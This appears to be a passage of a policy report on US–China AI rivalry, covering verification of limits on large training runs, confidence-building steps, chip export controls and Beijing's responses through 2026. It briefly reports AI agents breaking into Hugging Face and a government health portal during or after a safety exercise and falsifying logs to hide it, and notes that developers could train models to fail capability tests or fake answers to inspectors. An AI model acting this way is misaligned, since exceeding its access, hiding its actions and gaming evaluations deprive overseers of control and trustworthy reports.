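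Making weapons easier to recognise has a precedent. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for missiles and spacecraft, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos and space rockets stood on open pads. Vaynman and Volpe credit this change with making missile limits possible, while Coe and Vaynman give more credit to better spy satellites. If both explanations are partly right, governments should improve both their sensors and the markings on their weapons.

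But a watermark identifies only the systems of a state that chooses to use it, and a government planning to dominate its rivals would leave it off. Vaynman and Volpe accept that their cartel would work only if cheating gave a state no more than a small, brief advantage, and if the first country to build AGI did not gain a massive ability to eliminate its adversaries. The cartel could therefore make ordinary military competition less deceptive, but it would do little to reassure rivals worried about a decisive strategic advantage.

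The same is true of their other suggestion, to regulate what countries do with AI instead of what they possess. Other states can detect an attack more easily than an algorithm, but they can respond only after the damage is done. A rival that expected to be helpless by then would want an earlier warning.

A limit on all very large training projects would cover both military and civilian AI, so no one would need to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers had a similar option between the world wars, when they could have banned all motor vehicles to keep armies from mechanising. Violations would have been easy to spot, but no economy could have afforded the ban. A limit on the largest AI projects would be far less drastic, though it would still have some economic cost.

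### What inspectors could check

The most detailed plan for checking such a limit comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They interviewed 18 experts and concentrated on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. An inspector would have to confirm four things:

- that the declared models and their outputs came from the declared work
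- that those models have the properties the agreement requires
- that known data centres are not doing other, undeclared work
- that nobody has hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips

A cheat would choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch, so the whole system is only about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation in any of the first three tasks but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful cheat would build a hidden data centre and face a 30% risk of being caught. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent methods, each of which could contribute to all four tasks.

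| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Each chip records traces of its work for confidential analysis | The other side may not trust the chip's maker, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
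| Power meters and similar sensors | Inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for the power used, and rerun parts of it | The analysis needs a separate computing centre that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
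| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | Outsiders can't easily confirm the findings |

Only the last three could begin without much preparation. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technical methods, and that cheats could probably get round them until research advanced considerably. Some of the devices would work with existing chips, so a country might not have to replace its data centres. Like the missile-factory sensor, the network taps and power meters are meant to reveal a narrow piece of information without exposing a company's models or code.

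Small measurement errors matter more in a large data centre. If a site has 100,000 chips and its power meters are accurate to within 5%, the operator could use up to 5,000 chips for secret work without the inspectors noticing. A project of that size would count as large by the definition Baker and colleagues use, although they say a practical agreement might set a much higher threshold.

Large data centres are still much easier to count than a model's abilities are to measure, because each one contains thousands of chips, costs billions of dollars and uses a great deal of power. A model's measured ability depends on which tests the examiners choose and what tools they give it. Passing a test shows that the model has an ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks one, since the examiners may have prompted it badly or the developer may have trained it to fail. A leader that wants to calm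 its rival usually has to prove that its AI lacks an ability, which is harder than proving that it has one.

Testing the products a company sells would not solve this. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest company could recognise the inspectors' questions and fake the answers, and that such tests would miss any model the company kept to itself. Even if the company answered honestly, the results would not show whether the agreed limit, such as a cap on computation, prevented the danger that worried the rival.

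Whether inspectors can verify a promise also depends on what it limits. They could check whether America had kept to a limit on AI training. But a promise of restraint, as Patell and Guest define it, limits only how America uses its AI, so inspectors would have no violation to find until America began using its AI in a way it had promised not to.

Promises to share AI are easier to check. Baker and colleagues describe a possible rule requiring a country to give others access to its best model. Inspectors would confirm that the answers came from that model and that it outperformed the developer's other models. Such checks could make Amodei's offer of paid access more believable, although America could still cut it off later.

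### Proving that nothing is hidden

The hardest claim to prove is that no secret project exists, because inspectors would have to rule out every place where one might be. They could use satellites to spot a large building using a lot of power, but not a smaller project spread across several ordinary data centres. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to large projects, and acknowledge that a powerful model might be dangerous even when it runs on only a few chips.

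People may be more useful than instruments for detecting a secret AI project. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed hidden from the American public, but Soviet spies knew about it. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a secret AI project, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one would succeed. But they may not be independent, because a government could make all three less likely to work by limiting the project to a few hundred carefully chosen people.

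A search that finds no secret project can still reassure a rival. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that America has a secret project that would end in China's subjugation. In the earlier signalling example, a rival would attack if it put the danger above 20%. If a search that detects such projects 80% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8%, and Beijing no longer has reason to attack. But a rival that could use cheap, covert sabotage would tolerate only a 2% chance. To reassure that rival, the search would have to detect such projects more than 95% of the time.

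The leader's intentions are also harder to verify because it owns so much more computing power. American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much as their Chinese competitors, so if inspectors could not account for 6% of it, America could be hiding a project almost as large as everything those competitors have. Since 6% of China's computing power would support a far smaller project, America would have to account for its chips much more precisely than China to give equal reassurance.

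Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a state's refusal of an inspection as a sign of a violation, as happens with nuclear inspections. Otherwise a state could hide a violation by refusing to be inspected. But Iraq refused some inspections for a different reason, and America wrongly concluded that it was hiding a violation. An AI agreement would need an alternative for sensitive sites, such as a sealed instrument or a neutral inspector, so that a state could show that it was complying without revealing its secrets.

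### Which steps to take first

America can start reassuring its rivals before a complete inspection system exists. The table ranks four more modest steps by how much reassurance they provide relative to the secrets they reveal, from best to worst.

| Step | What it could reassure a rival about | What it would give away |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare computing power | How large a secret project could be | The location and size of data centres |
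| 2. Give notice of large training runs | Whether a sudden leap is coming | The timing and scale of the next model |
| 3. Share safety-test results | Whether the leader takes accidents and misuse seriously | Some of what the model can do, and perhaps how to make it do it |
| 4. Allow on-site inspection | What the chips are actually doing | Security arrangements, and possibly models and code |

Declarations of data centres come first because the other steps would achieve little without them. A notice about one training run would not reassure a rival that does not know what else America could be running. A list of data centres would barely help China build better models, but it could help China attack the sites. Mueller warns that openness may calm a rival while making it better able to strike. The added risk is small for the largest sites, which satellites can already see, and America could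 declare smaller ones only by region.

China might have more to lose from declarations, because they could reveal smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. America might therefore have to offer something in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how buyers used exported chips, America could replace some blanket bans with narrower rules. That would give China a reason to be open, but it would also let China buy more chips and reduce America's lead.

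America could send notices of training runs through the AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in 2026. It should announce every run above a fixed size, because a single unusual notice could look like the kind of deadline that has prompted attacks before. The notices wouldn't have to name the sites.

Safety-test results rank lower because they may alarm a rival. Evidence that a model refuses to help design a biological weapon should reassure everyone, but if tests show that it can break into a well-defended network, a rival learns that it has a new reason to worry and how serious the threat is. America could share its testing methods and the results for its safeguards while withholding the details of successful attacks. Even then, China would not know whether the tested model was America's best.

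All four steps assume that the truth would be reassuring. If America had an unreleased model far ahead of anything China knew about, honest declarations would confirm Beijing's fears. America would then need to accept a limit on what it did next, as well as disclose what it had already done.

On-site inspection would reassure China most, since none of the other steps can show what a data centre is doing. It comes last because human inspectors would see too much and the instruments that could replace them are not ready. The two countries could start with commercial data centres that do no military work. Coe and Vaynman point to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which allowed close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but kept inspectors away from military bases. This left gaps in the monitoring, but demanding complete access might have prevented any agreement.

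## How Beijing has received American controls and assurances

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and in 2026 it also offered China modest assurances about AI. Beijing's responses are the most direct evidence of how China reacts to an attempt to keep a technological lead over it. So far it has protested, held back minerals that American industry needs and encouraged Chinese companies to make their own chips, while continuing to meet American officials.

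### Controls and replies since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued two rules to keep advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment from strengthening China's armed forces. The limit on chips depended partly on how fast they exchanged data with each other, so Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sold China versions with slower connections. In October 2023 the department switched to measuring a chip's computing power relative to its area. It also covered more equipment and extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop middlemen from passing chips on, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

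China first complained to the World Trade Organization, then began using its own exports as leverage. From August 2023 it restricted gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). Later measures followed at shorter intervals.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Wider controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to America |
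| April 2025 | Worldwide tariffs | Controls on seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Controls on companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones | Wider controls on rare earths |
| November 2025 | One-year pause in the ownership rule | One-year pause in the ban and the newest controls |
| December 2025 | Permission for licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip | Few orders |
| November 2026 | New rule on overseas data centres | Protests, then a two-month extension of the pause |

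China also responded to American measures other than chip controls. It imposed rare-earth controls in April 2025 after Trump's tariffs, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes. China's responses became more effective over time. Its export controls helped to make Washington back down in the trade war of 2025 because China dominates the supply of several key minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

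Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. As part of it, the United States suspended the ownership rule, which had been in force for only about six weeks (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). China allowed exports of the minerals again but kept its general licensing system, and it still bans sales to the American armed forces.

The H200 sales were the largest American concession on chips, and China has made little use of it. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, describes a "paucity of orders" in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and attributes it to China's efforts to build its own chips. Beijing may not want its companies to depend on a supply that Washington can cut off. If so, it might also see little value in Amodei's offer of paid access to American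 models. But some Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad, which gave them another reason not to buy H200s.

### The rule on overseas data centres

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close that route. It now requires a licence when advanced American chips in a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a China-based company with more than a set amount of computing power. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly that of 760 H200s. Leading developers train their models on many thousands of chips, so small customers can stay under the limit but the largest projects cannot. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

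The rule reaches chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre later starts providing a Chinese company with that much power, it must get permission then. Some operators that already do so have until 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI" is the administration's term for AI.)

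The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that rented overseas data centres would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. If America cut off both completely, China would have little more than 60% of the advanced computing power it had expected.

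The actual loss will probably be smaller. The Commerce Department will consider licences case by case, and it has exempted computing for systems that recommend content to users. Chinese companies can also keep renting chips inside the United States. Washington could monitor them more easily there and cut them off at any time, so the rule pushes Chinese developers towards computing power that America controls.

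Moonshot, which rents most of its computing power abroad, is especially exposed. According to The Business Times, a person familiar with the company's operations told Reuters that its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not appear until around mid-2027 and that computing capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. Z.AI's next flagship model is already late, partly because American companies have got better at blocking distillation, and it could also slip into 2027.

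How much this matters in the long run depends on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Investors expect the controls to help Chinese chipmakers. The day after the announcement, shares in MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6%, while shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%.

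### Protest without retaliation

Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chip* quotes Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, calling the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". The commerce ministry said that America had departed from the consensus between the two presidents, meaning the trade truce. It threatened countermeasures only if America were to "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, so Beijing remained free to wait.

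Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting its pause in the minerals ban expire on 27 November, but on 24 November it extended the pause for two months. Shortly afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* suggests that Beijing held back because Xi wants stable relations before a party congress in 2027, because he seems to trust his personal rapport with Trump, and because nobody yet knows how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

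Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, gave another reason: different American agencies have "different practices", so China would be patient while Washington decided. But Katten reports that, by the Commerce Department's own account, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI talks with China. Beijing can therefore hardly blame the rule on one hostile agency, although it may find it convenient to do so in public.

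Zhao Minghao, of Fudan University in Shanghai, said more bluntly that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next American move goes further. Beijing will soon have several chances to re-escalate. The wider truce ends on 10 January 2027, the pause in the minerals ban on 27 January, and the grace period for some overseas data centres three weeks after that. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, so if Beijing retaliates this winter, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is responding to chips or tariffs.

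### What China says it wants

In public, Chinese officials treat the chip controls as unfair and AI itself as potentially dangerous, though they rarely connect the two. They accuse America of stretching the idea of national security to hold back China's development and of interfering in China's normal trade with other countries, but they do not say that American AI might one day disarm China.

Xi's own remarks on AI have been about control. At the White House in September he said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI development "is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could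 threaten human survival.

The essay matters because a trust dilemma requires both governments to be afraid. If China's leaders share the fears in their party's journal, they have a reason to want limits besides holding America back. But a warning can appear in a party journal without the government changing its plans, and a country that is behind would have reason to stress the dangers of racing even if it did not believe in them.

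China also wants a say in the rules for AI. On 28 September Guo called for a fair system of global AI governance centred on the United Nations, and said that China was willing to keep talking to America, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). He presented the talks as part of building a stable relationship based on respect, fairness and equality. Under Amodei's proposal, by contrast, a coalition of democracies would write the rules, and China could join only by meeting democratic standards.

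玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out more practical aims. It said the two countries should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one fails to report. Finally, it called for China to participate fully in discussions of AI and for more countries to have a voice. Its reporting requirements, at least, are more demanding than anything American officials have proposed in public.

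These statements are also a problem for the strategy of restraint. Beijing has complained about chips and status, but it has not expressed a fear that the United States would destroy the Chinese state. An American promise not to do so would leave those complaints unresolved. Governments seldom announce that they feel vulnerable, so the lack of such a statement is weak evidence that Chinese leaders feel safe. It does suggest that they would welcome a promise of restraint less than a change in the chip rules.

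### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the talks led to no regular meetings. They tried again in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the dialogue.

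The presidents made the arrangement official in Washington on 25 September. They established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet again by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said that the leaders had agreed to use that term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) reports, and it still calls the technology artificial intelligence. The two governments' differing accounts of the name are harmless but awkward.

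It is unclear whether the two governments have held a session of the dialogue since. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said on 10 November that there had been conversations at a technical level but nothing to announce. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 then reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the session had taken place.

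The incident channel could be useful if AI agents from one country broke into computers in the other. This has become a realistic possibility. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to know quickly whether America had done it deliberately.

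A phone call alone would not settle that, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The caller would need to provide evidence, such as records of what the agents had done. But the agents at Hugging Face had falsified logs to conceal their activity, so even an honest government might pass on false records.

Much of the channel also has yet to be built. Triolo points out that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or an AI-driven market crash would count, and who would be on each end of the channel.

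Regular talks can break down when they matter most. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military talks, including those on safety at sea. The maritime talks later resumed, and officers from both countries held them in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). China therefore continued the talks in the week of a major new chip rule, though it had cancelled them over Taiwan. One comparison can't prove much, but it suggests that Beijing regards chip controls as less provocative than Pelosi's visit.

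### An understanding that nobody wrote down

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That wording is close to what Xi said in September and does not mention military operations.

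In an earlier, narrower agreement in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Bessent's version would cover far more decisions, but it rests on one official's television interview, so China could break it without contradicting anything it had published.

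A government could also easily keep the agreement without much human control. An officer's ten-second approval of a list of targets would count as human involvement. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

Even a strictly followed rule would do little to ease the fear of a decisive lead. Like the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons, it would not stop a president from ordering a first strike.

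### What each signal cost

Judged by Quek's and Fearon's distinctions between kinds of cost, most of these moves are cheap.

| Move | What it cost the government that made it | How that government could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Officials' time | Cancel the next meeting |
| Incident channel | Little so far, but more if companies have to report incidents | Stop calling or answering |
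| Human involvement in military decisions | Nothing until a commander wants to break the rule | Ignore it, probably without the other side noticing |
| Licensed H200 sales | Some of the American lead, in return for revenue | Refuse new licences, though chips already sold stay in China |
| Two-month pause in China's minerals ban | Two months of pressure on American industry | Let the pause end |

If America broke any of these assurances, the penalty would be far smaller than the value of dominance. The chip sales differ from the others because a later president could not take back chips already in China. But the sales reassure Beijing by shrinking America's lead, and Trump defends them mainly as good business, so Beijing has little reason to read them as a promise.

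Beijing could learn more from the incident channel if Congress required American companies to report serious incidents and the government passed those reports on. America would then regularly reveal embarrassing facts about its best models. Doing so would harm a government that planned to use those models against China.

Remarks by Trump and Bessent partly weakened the assurances. After the September summit, Trump told reporters how far ahead America was and that he did not want to open up its AI to China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he was reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, Bessent announced the understanding on human involvement and said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous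 Chinese models.

### A rule and a summit in the same week

The Commerce Department released its rule on a Monday, as Trump was leaving for China. The rule took effect that Thursday, the day he met Xi. A Chinese analyst could conclude from the two events that Washington's assurances were insincere, or that it wanted both safety talks and a larger lead.

As in the signalling game, what Beijing learns from a signal depends on which kind of American government would send it. Suppose Beijing initially thinks Washington is equally likely to want an ever-larger lead or to be content with a comfortable one. The figures below are invented.

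| Event | Chance if America wants an ever-larger lead | Chance if a comfortable lead is enough | Beijing's suspicion after this event alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| America offers a dialogue | 80% | 90% | 47% |
| America tightens chip controls | 90% | 50% | 64% |

The offer of talks barely changes Beijing's view of Washington, because an American government would probably make it whether or not it was hostile. The controls affect that view more. If Beijing sees both, its suspicion that Washington is hostile rises from 50% to about 62%, so the talks do not make up for the controls.

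The circumstances could soften that judgement. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the industry's best-known opponent of the controls, had resigned amid a scandal the week before. Both events strengthened politicians who wanted tighter controls. If even a government content with a comfortable lead was 80% likely to tighten them under those conditions, the two signals would cancel out and Beijing's estimate would return to 50%.

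On 23 November Nvidia reinstated Huang after Trump lobbied for him. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told Bloomberg that Trump's support was very reassuring to the Chinese because it showed he believed in selling technology to China. But they could equally conclude that American policy depends on one man's preferences and can reverse within eight days.

### Provocation and leverage

The argument that American controls provoke Beijing rests mainly on the order of events. China banned mineral sales the day after the American controls of December 2024, and widened its rare-earth controls within weeks of the ownership rule in 2025. Dexter Roberts, also of the Atlantic Council, told Bloomberg that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. Brian Wong, of the University of Hong Kong, expects the latest rule to reinforce China's existing drive to do without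 American technology within two or three years.

The other side can point to the truce. Bloomberg reported in The Business Times that a tacit understanding had sustained it, with Washington holding off on new technology controls while China kept exporting the minerals. America had something to offer because it could threaten tighter controls. China stayed in the truce even after Washington tightened them, which it would hardly have done if it saw each new rule as an intolerable threat.

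But the truce is weaker evidence for controls than it first appears. Much of what America gained by easing them was access to minerals that China had withheld partly in response to earlier controls. China's leverage over America was at least as effective as America's over China. The two governments also traded chips for minerals rather than for limits on AI. The controls may have given America time and a larger lead, but there is no sign that they led China to show any restraint in building AI.

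America's lead may have helped to start the AI talks by making it more relaxed. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more room to approve the talks, though Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents are another plausible reason for the talks, and would have worried both governments whatever the size of the American lead.

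Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship now allows, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That supports Anthropic's expectation that talks would be more productive with a wider lead. But Burdette and Demelash argue that a rival that still hopes to catch up also has less reason to attack. If America widened the gap until China lost that hope, it could make both an agreement and a war more likely.

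American controls reliably annoyed Beijing and sometimes led it to retaliate, but both governments confined the dispute to trade and kept meeting. So far, this shows only that a lead of months is compatible with peace when China can get around some of the controls and still has ways to catch up.

### What trade retaliation cannot reveal

China's response to American chip controls does not show how it would act if it feared a decisive American lead. Since 2022 America has threatened to slow the growth of Chinese companies and delay their next models, and China has retaliated in kind. A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would face a different choice, and banning gallium exports would not protect it. Further rounds of chip controls and mineral bans would provide little more evidence about that choice.

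The record also covers only years in which China, unlike Japan in 1941, had other ways to get what it needed. The November 2026 rule closes some of them. If Chinese chips also fall short in 2027, the next few years could be a harder test than the last four.

Public records leave out the responses most relevant to a decisive lead. If China had stepped up its theft of American models, prepared to sabotage data centres or started a secret project of its own, it would not have said so publicly. Its silence about fear of an American monopoly and its patience in November could mean that the government is calm or that it is preparing quietly.

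China's military build-up is also hard to interpret. Satellite images revealed large new fields of missile silos in 2021, more than a year before the first broad chip controls, so those controls cannot have prompted them. Chinese leaders may have been worried about American missile defences or conventional weapons. AI could add to such worries without outsiders being able to distinguish its effect from that of other causes.

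If Beijing expected the American lead to become decisive, it might stop its laboratories from releasing their best models for anyone to download, move its AI researchers into secret programmes, or prepare its nuclear forces to launch on warning because of American advances in AI. Any of these steps would be better evidence of that expectation than further trade measures.
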